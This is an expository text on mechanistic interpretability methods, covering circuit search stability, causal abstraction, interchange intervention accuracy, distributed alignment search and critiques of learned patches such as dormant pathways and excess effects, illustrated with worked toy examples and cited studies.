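Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding different circuits. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may be able to compute the same function, or the model may contain several independent routes. Their results support the first two. To establish the third, they would need to ablate several circuits in the full model. They recommend running a search at least three times, keeping the connections that most runs select, and testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

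### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation should describe what the network actually does, so two incompatible explanations can't both be right. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't resolve the conflict, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. It would also be odd to reject an entirely different explanation only because its circuit has one more neuron. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

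On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions but describe the world in terms of different underlying entities.

The comparison with physics works only if the rival explanations agree everywhere. Circuits that agree on every tested prompt may still differ on a new prompt or under a new intervention, and then even someone who cares only about prediction and control has a reason to choose between them. Researchers can look for a case where the rivals disagree, as He and Wu did when they chose prompts with three possible answers. For example, they can ablate a connection that only one of two rival circuits includes and see whether the full model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, they should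 repeat the test with any likely backups ablated too.

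## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Two of He and Wu's models had the same connections but divided the work differently, so a map of the connections does not settle what the components compute. A proposed algorithm does specify this. For a network that adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, a researcher might propose that it first works out $a+b$ and then adds $c$. The usual test is the interchange intervention. The researcher copies part of the network's activity from a source run into a base run, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and checks whether both give the same answer. An ordinary patch shows only whether the output changes, whereas here the algorithm has to predict the new output. (Causal scrubbing, by contrast, never intervenes on the algorithm itself.)

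### The network and the algorithm as causal models

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory behind this test. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes its value from other variables. The addition algorithm has three inputs, an intermediate sum $s$ and an output $o$:

$$s = a + b, \qquad o = s + c$$

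An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If a researcher sets $s$ to 9, the output is $9 + c$ regardless of $a$ and $b$. The network is also a causal model, with a variable for every neuron and mechanisms given by its weights. It has far more variables than the algorithm, so the theory needs a criterion for when the algorithm accurately summarizes the network.

Merging many variables into one can cause problems if they have different effects. Zhang (2024), in the short survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, gives the example of total cholesterol, which seemed in experiments both to raise and to lower the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines HDL and LDL, which affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which of them increases. The variable $a+b$ avoids this problem only if the network's later layers treat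 the result the same way whether it came from adding 4 and 5 or 2 and 7.

To connect the two models, the researcher needs an alignment map. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of neurons, with no overlap between the sets, and a rule for translating the state of those neurons into a value of the variable. Any remaining neurons stand for nothing. The algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of the network $\mathcal{L}$ under this map if the following holds for every intervention $i$ that the map can translate:

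$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after the intervention, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values that all the variables settle on. The function $\tau$ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on neurons into an intervention on the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result (the left side) must give the same state as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm (the right side).

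If the hypothesis is that a set of neurons holds $a+b$, then their state on the input (4, 5, 7) stands for 9, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the network encodes 9. This mapping gives a meaning only to states that the network reaches on some input, which is why the test uses activations from other runs instead of zeros or invented vectors. If two inputs with different values of $a+b$ ever put the neurons in the same state, the hypothesis fails under that mapping.

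On a small enough problem, a researcher can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes as input and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one intermediate result and 531,441 for swapping both from different sources. The network and the algorithm gave the same output for every combination.

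### Swapping a partial sum

The addition example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a researcher thinks a site in the network, such as the output of one layer at one position, holds $a+b$. The base input is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7), whose sum is 16.

1. Run the algorithm on the source and record the intermediate sum, 4 + 5 = 9.
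2. Run the algorithm on the base with $s$ set to 9. The predicted answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Patch the site's activation from the network's source run into its base run.
4. Compare the network's answer with 12.

If the site holds $b+c$ instead, the answer should be 1 + (5 + 7) = 13. An answer of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, and an answer of 16 would mean that it carried over everything the output depends on.

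Some sources cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. The 2021 paper illustrates the swap with the source (4, 5, 6), where each number is 3 higher than in the base (1, 2, 3). Both hypotheses then predict 12, so a network that computed $b+c$ first would pass a test of $a+b$. The paper's full criterion avoids this by requiring agreement on every possible pair of inputs, but a researcher who tests only a sample has to include pairs for which the hypotheses predict different answers. The table shows the predicted answers for this base.

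| What the site carries | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| $c$ | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| $a+c$ | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| $b+c$ | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| All three | 16 | 15 | 19 |

With the source (4, 5, 6), the answer shows only how many of the numbers the site carries. The source (4, 5, 7) distinguishes $a+b$ from $b+c$, but not $b+c$ from $a+c$. The source (4, 6, 9) distinguishes all eight possibilities, because the three numbers rise by 3, 4 and 6, and no two combinations of these have the same sum.

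No choice of source can distinguish a site that holds the sum $a+b$ from one that holds $a$ and $b$ separately, because copying both numbers has the same effect on the answer as copying their sum. To tell these apart, the researcher has to look for a smaller part of the site that carries $a$ alone.

Rival algorithms can differ in more than the order of their steps. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. One hidden neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$ and another computes $x_2 - x_1$, with negative results replaced by zero. A third computes $x_1 + x_2$, and the output is half the sum of all three. The paper abstracts this network as a simpler algorithm that checks which number is larger and then returns it.

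The network and the simpler algorithm agree on every ordinary input but not after a swap. With base (1, 5) and source (4, 1), copying the first two neurons from the source makes the network return ½(3 + 0 + 6) = 4.5. In the algorithm, the same swap carries over the result that the first number is larger, so the output is the base's first number, 1. By the paper's own definition, the simpler algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of this network. The two neurons encode how far apart the numbers are as well as which is larger, and the network uses the size of that difference.

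### Interchange intervention accuracy

Few trained networks pass every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share that they pass:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_{x'}(x) = \mathcal{H}_{x'}(x)\,\big]$$

$D$ is the set of tested pairs, each with a base $x$ and a source $x'$. $\mathcal{L}_{x'}(x)$ is the network's answer on the base after the swap, and $\mathcal{H}_{x'}(x)$ is the algorithm's. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The table lists five swaps with invented results.

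| Base | Source | Predicted by $a+b$ | Predicted by $b+c$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | (1, 2, 3) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (6, 1, 2) | (3, 4, 9) | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| (3, 8, 1) | (9, 6, 2) | 16 | 11 | 12 |

The network's answer matches the $a+b$ hypothesis in four of the five rows, so the IIA is 80%. For $b+c$ it is 20%. But the third row can't distinguish the two hypotheses, and in the fourth row $a+b$ is 7 in both inputs, so a swap with no effect would also have matched. Only the other three rows test the claim. The network passes two of them and fails the last, where the answer stayed at 12, the ordinary sum of the base.

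IIA is an average over base inputs, source inputs and, if the researcher tests several variables, the choice of variable to swap. Changing how often each input or variable appears in the test can change the score even if the network stays the same. For example, if the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. The score depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't measure how confident the network was or whether other parts of the network were in the states that the algorithm implies.

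### What 90% can hide

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are digits from 0 to 9, and the site holds $a+b$ correctly except when the sum is 15 or more, which is true of ten of the 100 possible pairs. If the researcher draws sources at random and the swap fails in exactly those cases, the IIA is 90%. A network that failed at random on one swap in ten would get the same score. But in the first network the hypothesis is always wrong for sums of 15 or more, and a test that used only small digits would have given an IIA of 100%. Breaking the score down by the value of the swapped variable would reveal the difference between the two networks.

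A map that is wrong throughout can even get a high score. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network that takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and answers "true" only if both are true. The network has two hidden neurons and does so when their sum is above 1.8.

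| $p, q$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The obvious hypothesis is that the first neuron holds $p$ and the second holds $q$. We can test this by copying the first neuron's value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). This should make $p$ true, and since $q$ is already true, the answer should become "true". Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

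That is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA for the first neuron is 94%, and the second neuron has the same score. Yet each neuron mixes both inputs, and the same failure will recur whenever this pair is tested. The score is high mainly because 12 of the 16 swaps shouldn't change the answer, so a patch that did nothing would score 75%. One of the four swaps that should change the answer fails.

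### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an IIA of 70% means that a hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested seven hypotheses at each of its 12 layers: that part of the residual stream held one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. (They found that part by training, using the method described below.)

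Up to layer 4, each number could be swapped by itself, which suggests that the model had not yet added any of them. By layer 11, only the full-sum hypothesis fitted. In between, the hypotheses about single numbers and partial sums were only partly accurate. Among the partial sums, $a+b$ fitted best, probably because the model processes the input from left to right and has no access to $c$ when it processes $b$.

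The full-sum hypothesis scored 100% at every layer, including layers where no addition seemed to have taken place. It predicts only that the swap will produce the source's answer, which happens whenever the swapped part carries everything the output depends on. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it is always accurate but explains nothing about the intermediate steps.

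They suggest that the middle layers are in different states for different inputs, and propose combined models that assign each group of inputs its own algorithm. For example, a combined model might say that the network adds $a$ and $b$ first when $a$ is at most 3, and $b$ and $c$ first when $a$ is from 4 to 6. It would assign inputs with larger $a$ to the trivial model, which makes no claim about them. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs it makes a claim about, which is 60% in this example.

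To form the groups, they first test swaps between every pair of inputs, in both directions. For each hypothesis, they rank the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed, and add inputs to a group while the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its hypothesis, then continue the search with the remaining inputs.

The clearest gains came from a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated short true-or-false expressions with up to three negations. At layer 10, with a threshold of 100%, two combined models covered 75% and 88% of the 64 possible inputs, while their component hypotheses covered half or fewer. With a threshold of 80%, every hypothesis, combined or not, covered all the inputs. An IIA threshold of 80% was therefore too low to distinguish the hypotheses on this task, where a random answer is right about half the time.

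Combined models let researchers report exactly where a hypothesis holds, but some of the gain may come from how the search selects inputs. The search forms groups from swaps that succeeded, so even if failures were scattered at random, it could find some inputs among which every swap happened to work. The scores also leave out swaps between inputs in different groups. A combined model would be more convincing if a simple rule, such as the size of $a$, described the groups and then predicted which new swaps succeed.

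### Variables spread over many neurons

The 94% score in the tiny network has a simple cause. The network encodes $p$ and $q$ cleanly, but along axes tilted by 20 degrees from its neurons. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper deals with this by changing the coordinates before the swap:

1. **Rotate.** Describe the hidden states of both runs in coordinates turned by 20 degrees. The first coordinate now equals $p$ and the second equals $q$.
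2. **Swap.** Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's.
3. **Rotate back.** Convert the result into neuron values and let the network continue.

With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the rotated states are also (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate turns the base's state into (1, 1), and rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28. They sum to 1.88, and the answer is "true", as predicted. The swap changed both neurons but only one variable. Every other swap in these coordinates also gives the predicted answer.

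In a larger network, a variable may need several dimensions. Let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. They span a subspace, a flat $k$-dimensional slice of the space of activations. Swapping that subspace gives the new activation

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R R^\top \left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The product $RR^\top$ projects the difference onto the subspace, so the part of the base activation orthogonal to the subspace doesn't change. If $k$ equals the dimension of the activation, this is an ordinary patch of the whole activation.

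### Learning the rotation

In the tiny network, the researcher can read the angle off the weights. In a trained network nobody knows it, and distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation by training:

1. Choose a site in the network, a variable of the algorithm and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Draw a base and a source, and compute the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Make the swap in the network, using the current rotation.
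4. Measure the cross-entropy between the network's output and the algorithm's answer. This is low when the network gives that answer a high probability.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
6. After many repetitions, freeze the rotation and measure IIA on new pairs.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions to train a network's weights so that the network takes on the structure of a given algorithm. DAS instead leaves the network unchanged and searches for a structure that may already be there.

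Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to a small trained network that compares two pairs of objects, the same kind of task as the hand-built network for shapes. DAS found subspaces for both intermediate results, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", with an IIA of 100%. They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS again reached an IIA of 100%, for a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

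The second result was weaker than it seemed, because the subspace for "entails" split into two smaller parts, one for the identity of each word. The model was therefore storing the two words, not the relation between them. Replacing both words also replaces the relation, just as replacing $a$ and $b$ replaces their sum. The subspaces for "the pair matches" did not split into representations of the individual objects, so Geiger and colleagues conclude that this network represents the relation itself. IIA was perfect in both cases, so only the attempt to split the subspaces revealed the difference.

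### From small networks to large models

Before DAS, researchers had to test candidate locations one by one. The 2021 paper did this for networks trained on a difficult language-inference task, in which the correct answer depends on a tree of smaller comparisons between phrases. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of the test questions right, and swaps at some locations had the effects that the tree predicts. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such structure. These tests swapped whole representations, so they could have missed a variable that shared neurons with others. DAS removed that restriction and replaced much of the trial and error with training.

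The researcher still has to choose the number of dimensions. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does so by training a separate rotation for each size and keeping the best. This soon takes a lot of compute in models whose activations have thousands of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) therefore introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each rotated dimension gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the source contributes to the new activation in proportion to that weight. The compute needed for the search then grows with $m$ instead of $n \times m$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $m$ is the number of variables.

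Boundless DAS made it possible to study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a simple numerical reasoning task. The proposed algorithms used true-or-false intermediate variables, and Zhang reports that their alignments with Alpaca's activations held when the inputs and surrounding context varied.

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it in a flat subspace. Many researchers expect this to be the usual case (the linear representation hypothesis), but Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn against building it into the theory, citing simple recurrent networks with "onion" representations that no rotation can separate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of DAS, which allows any learnable, invertible function in place of the rotation and includes a leftover subspace for activity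 that doesn't affect the behaviour. More flexible functions can find variables that a rotation would miss, but unless their flexibility is limited, a high score is little evidence that the network carries out the proposed algorithm.

### The claim that a high score supports

If the researcher fixes the alignment map before the test, a high IIA supports the structural claim that, on the tested inputs, the chosen part of the network plays the role of the chosen variable in the algorithm. The map has to come from outside the test, for example from the network's design or an earlier study. The same score supports less when DAS has learned the map, because training selected the rotation for making swaps succeed, even though testing on new pairs guards against a rotation that fits only the training pairs.

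The score does not show that the network needs the site, that the site could produce the behaviour alone, or that the effect transfers to new kinds of input, and each of these claims needs a separate test.

Successful steering can't replace an interchange test, because adding a vector can control the output through activations that have the same value on every input (Geiger et al., 2025). Swapping those activations between runs would change nothing, so they can't represent one of the algorithm's variables when the network runs normally.

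The claim also covers only the variables that the researcher swapped. A high score for $a+b$ does not show where the network keeps $c$. To claim that the network carries out the whole algorithm, the researcher needs to swap each intermediate variable separately and then several together from different sources, as in the test of the hand-built network. According to Méloux and colleagues, a perfect score on all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. Even then, it is safer to write "an algorithm" than "the algorithm", because two different algorithms passed every swap in their XOR network.

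If the site was chosen in advance, a researcher could report the result like this (the numbers are invented): "We swapped the layer-7 activation at the second number between 5,000 pairs of inputs for which $a+b$, $a+c$ and $b+c$ predict three different answers, all different from the base input's original answer. The network gave the answer predicted by $a+b$ in 96% of swaps overall, and in at least 91% of swaps for each value of $a+b$."

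## What a high interchange score leaves open

A high IIA is weaker evidence when the researcher had to search for the alignment map. A flexible enough map can make almost any network pass the test. Even intervening on a single learned direction can change the answer through a route that the unaltered network doesn't use, or change it more than the network's own signal would.

### A perfect map for any algorithm

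Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- One could number all the possible inputs in a list. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs never put a layer in the same state, so no layer loses information about the input.
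- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

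In the addition example, the map describes a layer's state with a new set of coordinates, one of which is supposed to hold $a+b$. The proof relies on the fact that inputs can be numbered in a list, while there are too many real numbers for any list. The map can therefore give every state its own code and make each coordinate identify the state on its own. The coordinate for $a+b$ then identifies the whole input, so one can work out $a+b$ from it even if the network never adds the two numbers.

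The intervention now swaps that coordinate from the source (4, 5, 7) into the base (1, 2, 3). The $a+b$ coordinate then identifies the source and the spare coordinate identifies the base, a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into a state of the network, and nothing restricts which one. The algorithm predicts 12, so the map can send the combination to a state that makes the network output 12. There are enough such states to do this for every possible swap. The map is then a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only reads them out.

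The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a map. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks of various sizes as maps and measured IIA on new pairs. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the most flexible map scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

They also tested the two-names task on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. A flexible map scored close to 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two largest models learn the task. The largest starts to learn it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly on that model at every stage of training.

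Non-linear maps also removed a difference between layers. With linear maps, IIA on the paired-objects task was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which looked like evidence about where the network stores its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers.

### Restricting the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does, because a rotation can't store a separate answer for every pair of inputs. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But the researcher may have hoped to find out whether the network stores its variables linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may learn part of the task too.

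Another option is to report IIA for maps of increasing complexity. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off, because a powerful probe can memorise the property it is meant to detect. They proposed several ways to penalise complexity but never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues think their results favour linear maps on the two-names task, but say they cannot justify that intuition formally. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise examining the trade-off case by case.

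Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces it to an early view that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the system's states to the computation's states. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy.

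Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper includes an example that needs no elaborate map. One circuit checks whether its first two inputs match and whether its last two match, then outputs whether these results agree. A second circuit also checks the first two inputs, but computes the final answer from all four in a single step. The second circuit can be redescribed using a new variable for whether its first result agrees with its final answer. This variable always equals "the last two inputs match", so changing only the description turns the second circuit into the first. But setting the new variable in the second circuit requires choosing the final answer according to the first result. Whether the two circuits count as the same therefore depends on which interventions one accepts as basic.

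Geiger and colleagues want a representation to have the right causes and effects within a working system, and argue that such questions are best pursued in connection with generalisation and prediction. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, flexible maps did well on new sentences with names seen in training, but IIA was low when the names were new. A test of generalisation should therefore include new values as well as new combinations of old ones.

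### A dormant pathway

A linear map can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. The table shows the results of copying different parts of the hidden state from a source with $x = 5$ into a base with $x = 1$.

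| What the researcher copies | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The first neuron | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The second neuron | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The first and second neurons | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the direction halfway between the first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ along $v$ because the first neuron differs, and changing the state along $v$ also changes the second neuron. The patch therefore turns a difference that doesn't affect the output into one that does. It gives the source's answer for every pair, so its IIA is 100%, even though it doesn't change the neuron that normally carries the signal.

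Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. The final step of an MLP layer multiplies many hidden activations by a matrix, and changes to those activations along many directions have no effect on the result. There are therefore many candidates for the disconnected half of the combination.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. DAS learned a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the layer's whole activation raised it by 8%. In the residual stream, patching along a learned direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual vector. A drop of more than 100% means the model favours the other name on average. They consider the residual-stream direction faithful because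 it also fits the known circuit in further experiments.

They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights. A fact edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that successful edits are such weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

### The dispute over the diagnostic

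Makelov and colleagues test for dormant pathways by splitting the learned direction into a part that the MLP layer's final matrix maps to zero and a part that affects the layer's output. They then patch along the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, they call the original effect an illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this diagnostic to the third neuron of the small network, which does carry the signal. The part of the neuron's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, an increase of 20% of the original effect, so the diagnostic wrongly rejects the neuron.

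By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the diagnostic rates it above the correct one. Wu and colleagues report that the original code also rescales the remaining part to length 1, which they say would make the correct direction look even worse. In this network, rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, so the diagnostic still doesn't identify the correct one.

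Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The learned MLP directions had an interchange intervention accuracy between 0% and 4.2%, on a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They would call that a failure to find anything, and they compare it with the roughly 85% they measured in Alpaca, even in demanding tests on new kinds of input.

More broadly, they object to the word "illusion". The small network can be read as computing $x - x + x$, where two copies of the input cancel and the third reaches the output. Patching along the misleading direction separates the two copies that cancel. On this reading, the patch reveals a real fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect can be described this way, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pairs of signals that exactly cancel.

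Wu and colleagues are right about the diagnostic, and a researcher who had relied on IIA would not have been misled by the GPT-2 example. But the small network shows that a researcher can be misled even when IIA is high. The claim the researcher makes matters more than whether the network's hidden pathway is called a latent structure or an illusion. The patch shows that the network *can* produce the answer through that direction, but not that it does so when unaltered. In GPT-2, the −8% for the whole MLP layer is evidence that it doesn't.

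### States the network never reaches

In the misleading patch, the second neuron has a value of 2, although no input moves it from 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that interventions often put networks in states that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that at least one such swap will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

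In measurements on real models, too, patching along an average difference, replacing a state with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and Boundless DAS all produced sets of states that differed more from natural states than natural samples differed from one another.

An intervention can put a model in an unfamiliar state without invalidating the result. If later layers respond only to a coordinate's sign, moving that coordinate from 2 to 10 doesn't affect them. The paper calls such a departure harmless, and calls a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in situations that the experiment doesn't cover. The same departure can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. For example, a change that leaves the final answer intact may still alter what an intermediate layer computes, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

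The paper partly remedies this by adding a training penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones. The penalty reduced departures from natural states without lowering accuracy when used with Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model. A modified version of the penalty improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks.

The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious departures. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that there was still no principled way to tell them apart, and that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Measuring distance from natural states doesn't solve this problem either. The part of a change that lies along one direction is never longer than the whole change, so a patch along that direction can open a hidden pathway while moving the state less than an ordinary patch would.

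### When part of a state does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned patches with copying the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. In published results, patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than copying the whole state, even though the direction is only part of that state.

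Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient, which describes how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. To first order, meaning that one ignores any curvature in the response, copying the whole state changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$. Copying only the part along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

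If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are directions at right angles that together span the whole space, the parts of $\Delta$ along them add up to $\Delta$. Their effects therefore add up as well:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(d_j) = w \cdot \Delta$$

If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts together must move the output in the opposite direction. This holds exactly in the three-neuron network, because the network is linear and the effects of its parts add up. Copying the misleading direction raises the output by 4, copying the direction at right angles to it, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers it by 4, and copying the third neuron raises it by 4. The total is 4, which is the effect of copying the whole hidden state.

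Copying part of the state can also have a larger effect than copying all of it, without isolating the variable any better. Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does copying the first coordinate, the only one that differs between the runs. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate. Copying the component at right angles to that direction has an effect of −0.207. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is another case of a dormant pathway.

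How far a single direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle $\theta$ between the average change in the state and the direction that the output reads. If that second direction is the same for every pair, the maximum is

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Among tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which gives a maximum of about 3.3.

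### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". They patched from matching negative reviews and measured the change in the logit difference between "terrible" and "great". Let $T$ be the change from replacing the entire input. Copying the whole final state also gives exactly $T$, because the model computes its logits from that state. Patching a single direction that DAS learned in the same state gave 2.98 $T$.

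DAS's cross-entropy objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer even after the patch has matched the effect of the real input. To test whether this causes the patch to exceed that effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective and kept the same initial directions. They ran up to 90 tasks on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

In 1,124 combinations of model and task, intervening on some direction in the final state could produce an effect larger than $T$. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of them. When DAS was trained with a squared error that penalised any departure from $T$, the learned effect was typically within about 3% of $T$. The larger effect is a real response of the network, but the training objective determines how much of it DAS finds.

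They then mapped six smaller models layer by layer. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the site's whole state. Using $T$ as the squared-error target didn't solve the problem here, because a single site normally carries only part of the total effect. When the target was instead the measured effect of copying that site's whole state, the learned effect came close to it.

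Much of the excess inside the network depended on changes in attention. Patching a learned direction can make the last word attend more to the patched site, even where copying the whole state barely changes that attention. Freezing all later attention weights at their normal values removed 58% of the total excess over the whole-state patches, while the whole-state patches kept 90% of their effect.

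The same problem affects rankings of methods. CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects, gives DAS a median score two to three times that of copying the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models, essentially all of this lead was excess at the sites that DAS selected, so the lead doesn't show that DAS locates a feature better. Scoring by accuracy can hide an excess but doesn't remove it, since two patches may both get every answer right while changing the logits by very different amounts.

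### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting three things with a learned effect:

1. **The whole-state effect.** Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, with a confidence interval. Also measure what the site adds when copied together with one other region of the same layer, and use whichever context gives the larger effect on the training pairs.
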